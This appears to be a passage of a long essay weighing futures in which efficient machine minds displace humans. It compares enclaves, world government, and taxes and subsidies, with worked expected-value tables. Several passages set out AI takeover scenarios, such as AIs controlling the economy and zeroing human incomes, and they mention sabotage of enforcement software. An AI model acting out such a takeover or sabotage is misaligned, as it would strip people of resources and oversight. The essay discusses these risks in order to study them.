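Toiling successors might meet the welfare requirement if they love their work, as Hanson expects uploads to. A hedonist would then have little to object to, but an objective-list theorist would still object to the lack of friendship and art. Either way, they fail the full-use requirement, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the minds that produced the most output also produced nearly as much well-being as possible.

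Flourishing successors do well on welfare because their lives are very good, but they fail on survival because none of them are human. They may govern themselves admirably, but that doesn't satisfy a standard about humans. They meet the standard of full use if very good lives are close enough to the best ones. People would probably still disagree about them after careful reflection. Shiller and Frick have both thought about it, and Shiller would welcome the successors while Frick wants humanity to continue.

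The enclave does the reverse if welfare is judged by the total, because humans survive but most resources produce no well-being. If welfare is judged only by how well each conscious being is doing, the enclave meets the welfare requirement too. Its residents govern themselves to a limited extent, since they can run their own schools and elections but have no control over the rest of the universe. They remain safe only because the test future is defined as one in which their share is protected.

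Shared flourishing is the most attractive of the five, but the description leaves out who is in charge. Humans might vote alongside digital minds, or a benevolent AI might look after them and make the decisions. Ball compares people after a handover to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it is going. Teslo would want to know whether humans shared control before calling it a good future.

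### Whether the enclave is a disaster

Bostrom calls something very like the enclave a disaster because of the "tremendous loss of opportunity". Strict property rights could protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but nobody yet owns the rest of the universe. Eudaemonic agents might settle some of it, but their more efficient rivals would get to most places first, so the enclave would lose nearly everything it could have gained.

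Others could reasonably find the enclave good enough. An enclave of a hundred billion happy people, with machines at work in the background, could be a common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative score for common-sense utopia is 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, so the same enclave could be a great success or an almost total waste, depending on the view. Frick would probably be content with it. The residents might add that nobody is upset that the Andromeda galaxy has no people in it now, so they needn't be upset if it fills up with machines.

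Still, suppose the residents could turn a galaxy of machines into a galaxy of good lives without giving anything up. Most of us would probably want them to, which suggests that the lost opportunity matters at least a little. But an outcome can be worth improving without being a disaster. Bostrom's stronger claim holds only if lost opportunities still count in full when they are billions of times larger than anything people have now. They do on a linear view, but not on a bounded view with a low ceiling.

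The size of the loss also depends on what people would have done without the machines. Bostrom says the goal is to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, and accepts that robots without feelings could help by increasing the overall amount, even if they reduced those agents' share. Suppose people alone would have settled at most one galaxy, but with the machines' help civilisation reached all 20 billion, and people kept 0.01 per cent. They would have 2 million galaxies, and that enclave would be a huge success by Bostrom's measure.

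### Verdicts that hold on every standard

Although the standards conflict, some comparisons give the same result on all five. Unconscious successors fail every standard, though someone who cared only about preventing suffering, which is not one of the five, might welcome them. The enclave is at least as good as unconscious successors on every standard, because it adds people with good lives to an otherwise similar world. Flourishing successors are also at least as good as toiling or unconscious ones on every standard. Shared flourishing is at least as good as any of the other four futures, provided humans keep as much control over their own lives as they would have in the enclave.

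There is no such agreement about the enclave and flourishing successors. Survival and self-government favour the enclave. Full use favours the successors, as does welfare if one cares about the total. Reflection could favour either.

The enclave looks much better than toiling successors, but a total utilitarian might disagree. Suppose the enclave has 8 billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units of well-being, for a total of 800 billion. If there were 100 trillion toiling successors whose lives were each worth a hundredth of a unit, their total would be 1 trillion. A total utilitarian would have to prefer the toilers, even though their lives would be barely worth living.

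## What it would cost to prevent displacement

Shared flourishing is good by almost any standard, but competition may not lead to it. If agents that care only about output would win by default, somebody would have to restrain them, which could take a lot of resources or be dangerous. Shared flourishing is a less attractive goal if pursuing it risks a permanent dictatorship.

Bostrom sees two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, meaning conscious agents who still do things for their own sake. People could stop more single-minded rivals from arising, or change the rules so that eudaemonic agents compete successfully.

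### Stopping dangerous minds from arising

Preventing accidental changes is fairly easy. An upload could check that each copy matched the original before running it. Engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that a random error would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of producing a new variety.

But minds also change by learning, growing up and acquiring new abilities. Combining two harmless modules might produce a ruthless mind, or an ordinary upload might read a persuasive book and give up everything except work. Bostrom thinks a society might be able to prevent this only by banning self-improvement, experiments and social change, and he finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. He suggests that uploads could appoint trusted copies of themselves to reverse any change they wouldn't have approved of beforehand. That could help only people who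 want to keep their values.

Surely at least a few people alive today are single-minded enough to upload themselves, make as many copies as they can and happily give up leisure to make more. To prevent displacement, these people would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen. A government might refuse to upload them, but it would have to know what they wanted and catch everyone who uploaded illegally. Bostrom therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

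### Changing what pays

The other route is to accept that single-minded agents will appear, but to make their way of life less profitable. Laws and customs already help determine who prospers. A gifted burglar, for example, might do very well in a country without police. Bostrom rejects the complaint that such policies would prop up the weak, because who counts as strong depends partly on the rules.

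A ban on outsourcing mental work to specialist modules would waste a lot. Suppose that in an hour, hired modules produce $100 worth of engineering or $62 worth of teaching, while a whole mind produces $60 worth of either. A ban would lose $40 of output for every hour of engineering and $2 for every hour of teaching. A $10 tax on each hour of outsourced work would return teaching to whole minds and leave engineering to the modules. It would also raise money to subsidise eudaemonic minds. Bostrom therefore considers a tax and subsidy more efficient than a ban.

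The tax might not have to be large. If the joke-telling upload earns $90 for every $100 its workaholic rival earns, and there are as many jokers as workaholics, taking $5 from each workaholic and giving it to a joker leaves each of them with $95.

Like a minimum income for uploads, the subsidy would bankrupt the government unless it limited copying. The government would also have to decide who deserves the money, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Machines that feel nothing could learn to tell jokes to qualify for the subsidy, which would then protect joke-telling without protecting anyone who enjoys jokes.

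Bans make more sense for agents that would be dangerous even in small numbers. Bostrom suggests combining taxes with a ban on creating the most dangerous types, and Carlsmith gives the example of banning the creation of agents with locust-like values.

### Why people might not pay for what they want

People who value love and dancing can spend their own money on them, so it isn't obvious why governments should subsidise eudaemonic minds. Bostrom gives three arguments for doing so. The first two are that powerful rivals may steal that money and that people's descendants may stop caring about love and dancing. The third would apply even if property were safe and values never changed.

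The long-term survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, so everyone who wants it benefits whether or not they pay. Suppose a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future. Each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the minds die out. Yet all of them might have preferred that everyone paid a share.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how much people could lose this way. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values a little. If each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as one flourishing galaxy, each of them, acting alone, will choose simulations. But if they all switched, each would lose simulations worth 1,000 flourishing galaxies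 and gain a million flourishing galaxies.

People could try signing a contract that takes effect only if 90 per cent of them join. But each person would prefer to let the others reach 90 per cent and benefit without paying. In Forethought's model of such a contract among 100 million people, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts if each signatory would get a $900 benefit for $1, and 99 per cent of the time if the benefit is $90,000. Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation to hold out, but then one person could block the contract by refusing.

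Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund widely shared goals. This argument is good when people want something to exist far away, but weaker when they want to enjoy something themselves, since nobody needs a subsidy to keep seeing their own friends if they have the time. It also assumes that people will give more to a good cause when their money goes further, but many people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income whatever it achieves.

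### Why one country might not manage alone

Bostrom argues that a country could stop harmful selection at home but then face it again in competition with other countries. Suppose two countries start out equally rich. One reinvests everything it produces and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its output on friendship and art and grows by 9 per cent. After 300 years, the first country's economy is about 15 times as large as the second's. If the second country foresaw this, it might stop spending on art long before anyone invaded.

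He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such policies in place. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) adds that a singleton must be able to control major features of its territory, including taxation, and prevent any threat to its supremacy. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

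A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise went unnoticed. It could even be a moral code whose followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders, so that once enough people had joined, everyone else would benefit from joining too. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could keep control across space by delaying settlement until it could give all settlers a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on. This might work, but it would be very thorough indoctrination.

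The number of people who share control of wealth could greatly affect how much of it goes to good causes. In one of Forethought's examples, a ruler who controls $100 trillion spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on simulations of themselves. If 10 billion people share the same wealth and can coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the good they all value. But the result depends on what people want. A ruler whose selfish wants were easy to satisfy might have more left over for good causes than billions of people would.

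### Ways to avoid a single world power

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi is less sure that a single power is necessary. The essay discusses "evolutionary futures", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, and farming could take over most of the world without most people preferring it.

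A world government might prevent displacement. Political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, and Bostrom thinks this trend makes an eventual singleton (a single decision-making authority for the whole world) more likely than not. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and the trend could stop at two or three superpowers.

A world government might form if national elites merged and gradually handed power to global institutions, or if one country conquered the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left.

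Countries might also cooperate without a world government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Countries have also limited CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

Agreements about military or economic power are harder, because each side may doubt what the other is doing or will do next year. Assadi considers making countries deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or having rivals jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce their agreements. But each side might sabotage the bots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software that would cheat in an inspection of nuclear weapons. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Treaties also wouldn't restrain locusts, which wouldn't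 sign them.

Strong defences would make agreement less important. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't yet cross the ocean to reach them. If future communities could defend themselves with as little effort, they could ignore their more efficient neighbours.

Assadi estimates the risk of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that world government, cooperation and defence each fail to appear. Someone who thought each had an even chance of failing, given that the others had failed, would put the risk at 12.5 per cent or more. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to be almost 80 per cent confident in each. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk. However, the estimate assumes that competition would lead to an unwanted outcome whenever all three were missing, and an evolutionary future by this definition could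 still turn out well.

### When the protector becomes the danger

A bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation because, as Bostrom puts it, "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single country goes wrong, its citizens can emigrate or copy their neighbours, and other countries may overtake it or intervene. None of this could happen with a singleton, because there would be no countries outside it. A good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within its borders, but a bad one would have no reason to do so.

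Oppression could also last much longer than it has in the past. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers might even prefer stagnation, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes would threaten them.

Carlsmith compares suppressing future competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Suppressing them might require limits on reproduction, space settlement, technological progress and military power. People who call for such control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get an incompetent or tyrannical one. The controls might also fail. A government could suppress competition between companies while its own factions kept competing, and officials who sought power to protect good values might come to want power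 for its own sake.

Even a well-meaning world government might decay. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that software and legal codes grow tangled and hard to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall, while industries with many competing firms tend to keep improving. He wonders whether a simple world government with few interdependent parts would last longer. The comparison is suggestive, but firms and empires have rivals and a world government would not, so it's hard to know whether it would decay in the same way.

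In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a government that works well but has the wrong goals. If its goals were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might block every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. This would be the same gentle decline, under a government strong enough to prevent displacement.

Despite these risks, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition. Some of that restraint might be necessary anyway, to stop sadists from creating victims or to keep people from building weapons that could destroy everything. A listener at the talk said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they limit capitalism. Carlsmith largely agreed and said the true answer is sometimes boring.

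Democracies are an encouraging example, but they have always had other countries to compete with and learn from. It is less clear that a democracy would stay free and flexible if it ruled everything. Assadi also points out that if competition shapes history more than anyone's decisions do, we should doubt our ability to stop it. A failed attempt to control competition could still leave a tyranny behind.

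### Cheaper ways to protect people

Keeping humans comfortable may require far less power. Suppose the country that could grow by 10 per cent a year gave its human citizens 0.01 per cent of its output, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, and reinvested the rest. It would grow by 9.999 per cent a year, and after 300 years its economy would be only about 0.3 per cent smaller than its rival's. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is therefore much stronger if the aim is to fill the universe with good lives than if it is to keep people fed.

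In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey ways to share the wealth. They expect that once machines can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. AI software will earn a shrinking share because it can spread to all available hardware and will no longer be scarce. A "token tax" on the use of AI models might therefore help for a while but raise relatively little later.

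They favour either a basic income paid for by taxes on capital or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share in the machines. People couldn't buy or sell these shares, because a few owners might otherwise soon hold most of them again. The two policies could produce the same incomes, but a basic income leaves the machines with a small group of owners, who would have good reason to hide their wealth or lobby for lower payments.

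Owners could also move their capital to countries with lower taxes, so Growiec and colleagues think these policies would work better with international cooperation, which is much less demanding than a singleton. A tax on land would avoid some of the problem, because owners can't move land abroad.

All these policies assume that AIs never take control of the economy. Growiec and colleagues warn that if AIs did, they could set human incomes at zero. Governments could try to reduce that risk by forbidding AIs to own property, but if the AIs were conscious, the ban would look uncomfortably like slavery.

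### What each measure could secure

| Measure | Test future it could help secure | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Income or capital for every human | A human enclave | The use of most resources |
| Strong defences around human territory | A human enclave | Everything outside the territory |
| Ban on minds that suffer | None by itself, though it rules out miserable toilers | Human survival, and happiness |
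| Subsidy for conscious minds with good lives | Flourishing successors | Human survival |
| The same subsidy and a guaranteed human share | Shared flourishing | Safety from whoever enforces it |

The subsidy might not save humans from displacement, because happy uploads would also qualify for it and could still outbid humans for land and energy. Humans therefore need separate protection if both are to flourish.

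That extra protection would require far less than ensuring that the other 99.99 per cent of resources went to minds with good lives. Someone with an easygoing view could settle for a secure enclave rather than risk a singleton. Someone with a linear view might accept a greater risk of tyranny to control the rest of the universe, because they would see much more to gain from it.

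## How bleak futures are weighed against good ones

How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on how likely each possible future is and how good it would be. A small chance of a wonderful future may be worth less than a large chance of a decent one, and comparing them requires numerical estimates of each future's likelihood and value.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses a model with two factors:

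value of the future = chance of surviving × value if we survive

The second factor, which MacAskill calls flourishing, is a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and should then expect a future a tenth as good as the best. The value of the future is

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future would then be 10 per cent as good as it could be, its expected value is 0.08 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best possible future is 1. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as making survival certain.

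These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views, but the result is sensitive to them. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) presents a range of estimates as reasonable. If survival is 65 per cent likely and the expected future is half as good as the best, perfect flourishing would add only 1.9 times as much as perfect survival. If survival is 99 per cent likely and the expected future is 1 per cent as good as the best, it would add 9,801 times as much. Replying to a reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill pointed out that if the expected future is 10 per cent as good as the best, there is more to gain from flourishing as long as the risk of not surviving is below 90 per cent.

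A larger possible gain may be harder to achieve. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against focusing on flourishing, and claims only that the two goals deserve roughly similar priority.

The risk of catastrophe and the value of the future may also be linked. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 per cent and the future is worth 1 per cent. On average, the risk is 20 per cent and the future is worth 10 per cent. But if we learn that somebody has just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that we live in the badly run world, and we should expect a future worth only 1.9 per cent of the best. By the same reasoning, a society that only just avoided displacement might still have a poor future.

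### What counts as surviving

"Surviving" is a confusing name for the first factor, because humans can stay alive and still fail to survive in this sense. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* uses "not surviving" for anything that soon locks us into a future of almost no value, including a takeover by valueless machines that leave humans alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses "existential catastrophe" similarly, and one of its examples is evolution permanently eroding everything of value. Being replaced by unconscious successors therefore counts as a failure to survive, even if they last for billions of years, but human extinction may count as a success if our successors flourish.

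Forethought divides futures by value, with the threshold at a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. It considered dividing them by whether humans control them, but found that boundary too blurry. It also thinks a future outside human control could have considerable value, and that some people should try to improve such futures.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the world must choose between free competition and restraint. Under free competition, whoever produces most gets most of the resources. Under restraint, a strong authority protects people from more efficient rivals but has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanently oppressive. The numbers in this example are invented.

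The welfare standard here adds up well-being across all the resources available. The human-continuation standard mainly values humans surviving and running their own lives.

| Future | Welfare score | Human-continuation score | Chance under free competition | Chance under restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious successors | 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| Toiling successors | 0.05 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Flourishing successors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 25% | 0% |
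| A human enclave | 0.001 | 0.8 | 10% | 50% |
| Shared flourishing | 1 | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Permanent oppression | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |

To find the expected value of a policy, we multiply each future's score by its chance and add the results. On the welfare standard, free competition is worth

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.285

and restraint, leaving out the futures that score 0, is worth

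(0.5 × 0.001) + (0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.301

On the human-continuation standard, free competition is worth 0.155 and restraint is worth 0.70.

Someone who cares about human continuation has an easy choice, but on the welfare standard the two policies are nearly tied. If we move five percentage points of probability from unconscious successors to flourishing ones, free competition's welfare score rises to 0.330 and it becomes the better policy, though a shift of less than two points would be enough. Nobody can estimate so precisely how likely our successors are to be conscious and happy, so anyone who cares only about total welfare should have little confidence in either policy. The same five-point shift raises free competition's human-continuation score only to 0.160.

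We can also divide each result into MacAskill's two factors, counting the enclave as near-worthless on the welfare standard:

| Standard and policy | Chance of surviving | Average value if we survive |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, free competition | 50% | 0.57 |
| Welfare, restraint | 30% | 1 |
| Human continuation, free competition | 40% | 0.39 |
| Human continuation, restraint | 80% | 0.88 |

Restraint doubles the chance of "surviving" on one standard and cuts it by 40% on the other. Someone who cares about total welfare and wants above all to avoid a near-worthless future would choose free competition, even though it makes human extinction far more likely.

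The table also leaves out futures in which different groups share the universe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some groups might use their territory very well while others waste theirs, which would give the future an intermediate value. If the people in the enclave secured a tenth of all resources and used them as well as possible, the enclave's welfare score would rise from 0.001 to 0.1. Restraint would then be worth 0.35, enough to beat free competition even after the five-point shift. Negotiating a larger share for the enclave could therefore matter as much as forecasting machine consciousness more accurately.

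### Futures worse than nothing

No future in the example scores below zero, but some could be worse than an empty universe. If the toiling successors are slightly miserable and score −0.1 on welfare instead of 0.05, the value of free competition falls from 0.285 to 0.255. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. With that weighting, the toilers would score between −0.4 and −1, and free competition would be worth between 0.195 and 0.075.

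Oppression could also be worse than nothing. If it scored −0.3 on welfare, restraint's score would fall to about 0.27, below free competition's at the original odds. Someone worried about either miserable workers or tyrants can therefore get the result they favor by choosing which row of the table to make negative.

Negative futures also complicate the two-factor model. If the average future after survival were worth −0.1, an 80 per cent chance of surviving would give the future a value of −0.08, and making survival certain would lower it to −0.1. Forethought assumes that the average is positive. MacAskill accepts that risks of enormous suffering could be the top priority, but says the essays concentrate on making good futures better. That is a reasonable limit on their subject, but anyone who uses the model to choose between policies also needs to account for the risk of suffering.

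The comparison depends heavily on how far below zero the scores can go. Suppose everyone in the solar system lives a long life of agony. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a hell ten times that size would be many times worse, whereas making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it close to ten times better. If so, value may have an upper limit but no lower one. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this view by scoring the best feasible future at 1 and the worst at −10,000.

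On that view, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future would subtract 1 from the value of a policy, more than either policy is worth in the example. The choice would depend almost entirely on which policy made the worst future slightly less likely, which nobody has good evidence about. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that there may be a more basic problem, because in some probability distributions extreme values are so common that the average never settles on a number, however many cases one includes. Wilkinson thinks our evidence about the future supports such a distribution, and proposes a way to extend expected value theory to handle it.

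The comparison still has some use despite these difficulties, but they are a good reason to report the chance of terrible suffering separately. An expected value of 0.3 could come from the certainty of a modestly good future, or from a gamble between a wonderful future and one of terrible suffering.

### When a decent world scores almost nothing

A human enclave has a welfare score of 0.001, though billions of people may live there in peace and comfort. Like a common-sense utopia with a low score, the enclave can be a very good place to live and still fall far short of the best feasible future.

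Forethought points out that medieval peasants dreamed of Cockaigne, a land of endless food, sex and youth, and would probably think people in rich countries today already live there. We still find plenty to improve, but we don't conclude that our lives are worthless just because better ones are possible.

But the enclave's residents could still object to how the model scores their world. It counts equal increases equally, so going from an empty world at 0 to billions of good lives at 0.001 matters no more than going from 0.9 to 0.901, which adds a little to a civilisation that already fills most of the reachable universe. Many people would care far more about the first increase, and not just because they would be among the billions.

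Someone who feels this way can keep the arithmetic but give the enclave a higher score for welfare, say 0.8, which a common-sense utopia gets on a view where value has a low ceiling. At the original odds, free competition is then worth 0.365 and restraint 0.70. Even after the five-point shift, restraint is still better if the enclave scores more than 0.075. So the advice to gamble on competition assumes that a world of billions of happy people is worth less than a thirteenth of the best one. A linear view implies that it is worth far less than that, but people who are unsure about linear views shouldn't let a single score based on them settle the question.

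### Acting without knowing which standard is right

After the five-point shift, the two standards rank the options differently, so someone who finds both plausible still has to choose between them. Free competition does better than restraint on welfare, 0.330 to 0.301, but worse on human continuation, 0.160 to 0.70.

They could follow whichever standard they find more plausible. A person who was 60 per cent confident in welfare would then choose free competition to gain 0.03 and ignore a 40 per cent chance of losing 0.54. This seems reckless. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the rule can also lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory they find at all plausible.

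Another approach is to average the scores, weighting each standard by one's confidence in it. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call the general method maximising expected choiceworthiness. One would then have to be about 95 per cent confident in the welfare standard before choosing free competition, because the policies score almost the same on the welfare standard but very differently on the other.

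Averaging is fair only if a point on one scale matters as much as a point on the other. Both scales run from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice arbitrary. A utilitarian might say that far more is at stake if welfare is what matters, because the future could hold galaxies of happy minds. If a welfare point counted 20 times as much as a human-continuation point, someone who found the two standards equally plausible should choose free competition.

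Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against treating the distance from extinction to the best future as equal on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a view that puts no ceiling on value, this made the best future over a billion times better. If the best future's score must still be 1, every small improvement on Earth must count for less than a billionth of what it did before. It would be absurd for an astronomical discovery to make a moral view irrelevant to ordinary choices.

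They find it more plausible to rescale each view's scores so that all have the same variance, a measure of spread. This would change little in the example, because the two standards' scores already have nearly the same variance if we treat the five test futures as equally likely. Gustafsson argues, however, that following variance methods can also lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory.

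Moorhouse and MacAskill also show how much the result can depend on the method used to put different views of value on a common scale. They compare a safe option, which has a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, with a bold one, which has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally between a view with no limits on value, a view with limits in both directions and a view with only an upper limit. If the views are scaled so that the distance from extinction to the best future is the same on each, the bold option comes out far worse than extinction. If they are scaled to have equal variance, the safe option is slightly better than the bold one. If the scales are set by comparing the views in pairs, the bold option is much better. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019)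 similarly warns that we can't go straight from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, partly because there are many reasonable ways to compare moral theories.

Some choices don't require weighing welfare against human continuation. For example, moving five percentage points of probability from unconscious successors to shared flourishing adds 0.05 on both standards. People who are unsure what matters can look for such changes first, and debate how much welfare to trade for human continuation only when there are none left.

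### Why permanent choices favour delay

People can postpone choosing between standards, just as they can postpone replacement until they know whether machines feel anything. Suppose a civilisation is choosing between flourishing successors without humans and a human enclave, and finds two standards equally plausible. The successors score 0.9 on the first standard and 0.1 on the second, while the enclave scores 0.001 and 0.8. The successors average 0.5 and the enclave about 0.4, so the civilisation would choose the successors if it had to decide today.

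But suppose a century of reflection would reveal which standard was right. The civilisation could then choose the successors if the right standard was welfare, scoring 0.9, or the enclave if it was human continuation, scoring 0.8. Its average score would be 0.85 instead of 0.5, so waiting would be worthwhile even with a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. If reflection had only a 1 in 10 chance of settling the question, waiting would raise the average to 0.535, which would justify a risk of about 6 per cent.

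The gain comes from being able to change course, and displacement would make that difficult. A world with humans can still create successors a century later. Successors who had kept our DNA might be able to make new humans, though unconscious machines might never have a reason to. Even if they did, they couldn't bring back the people who had died or continue a culture that had ended.

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several ways to keep such choices open. Countries could agree to limit the computing power used for AI, which would give them more time to think before machines can do everything. Treaties on space or on the rights of digital minds could expire unless governments renewed them. A temporary ban could prevent claims to territory beyond Earth before the world agrees on how to share it.

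Delay is useful only if people use the time to think. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who avoids moral arguments because they might change his mind, and a society could avoid them too by setting up more committees. A delay might also become permanent. An authority that can stop every rocket for a century may not want to give up that power afterwards, and an expiry date helps only if somebody can enforce it.

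### What waiting costs

Waiting would be very costly for people who might otherwise have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. If superintelligent AI could give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance p that it killed everyone satisfied

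(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if p is below about 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery, where a patient may do better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon but could die in the meantime. When the model allows for gradual progress in safety, the best delay is usually zero or a few years. He often favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

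This calculation counts only people who are alive now. It leaves out future generations and digital minds with moral status, who matter most in comparing the test futures. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he wouldn't endorse this limited view all things considered, but that it could be one "caucus in a 'moral parliament'", where several moral views share influence over a decision. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

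People also benefit from fast progress only if the machines still serve them. An economy of machines might produce a cure for ageing that a 70-year-old with no wage, savings or vote could not buy. A fair comparison would therefore count the chance of displacement as well as the chance of sudden death.

The case for waiting changes greatly if we count future generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that each year of delay in settling the universe loses a huge number of possible happy lives, but that utilitarians should still care more about safety than speed. For a civilisation that could last a billion years, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of ruin by more than 1 in 10 million.

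These views don't have to conflict over every decision. A hospital can use AI to treat cancer while governments postpone letting AIs own land or claim other star systems. Sick people have a strong case for fast medical research, but they lose nothing if the ownership of other galaxies stays unsettled for another century.

### Why a modest probability can be enough

The example gave unconscious successors a 40 per cent chance under free competition. If the real figure is only 5 per cent, turning half of that into a chance of flourishing successors would add 0.0225 to the future's welfare score, slightly more than the 0.02 gained by making survival certain in MacAskill's example.

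People already worry about risks of this size. Forethought reports two estimates of the chance of human extinction this century: 1 per cent from superforecasters and 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus. Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 16 per cent. The US government values a life at $10 million. Using that figure, Forethought calculates in a supplement that reducing the risk of a catastrophe that killed every American by 0.1 percentage points would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans.

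A gentle displacement might kill nobody, so preventing it would count for little in that calculation. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a disaster, but far fewer worry about whether minds in the year 3000 will enjoy anything. If few people are working on the problem, a little more research could be unusually useful, provided people can do something about it, since a 5 per cent risk that nobody can change deserves less effort than a 1 per cent risk that somebody could halve.

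A modest risk can justify research without justifying drastic measures. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but make the future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian rule. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, refusing this government gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95. Following Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still mean accepting it. If the risk were 20 per cent, refusing would give 0.80, and accepting would be better.
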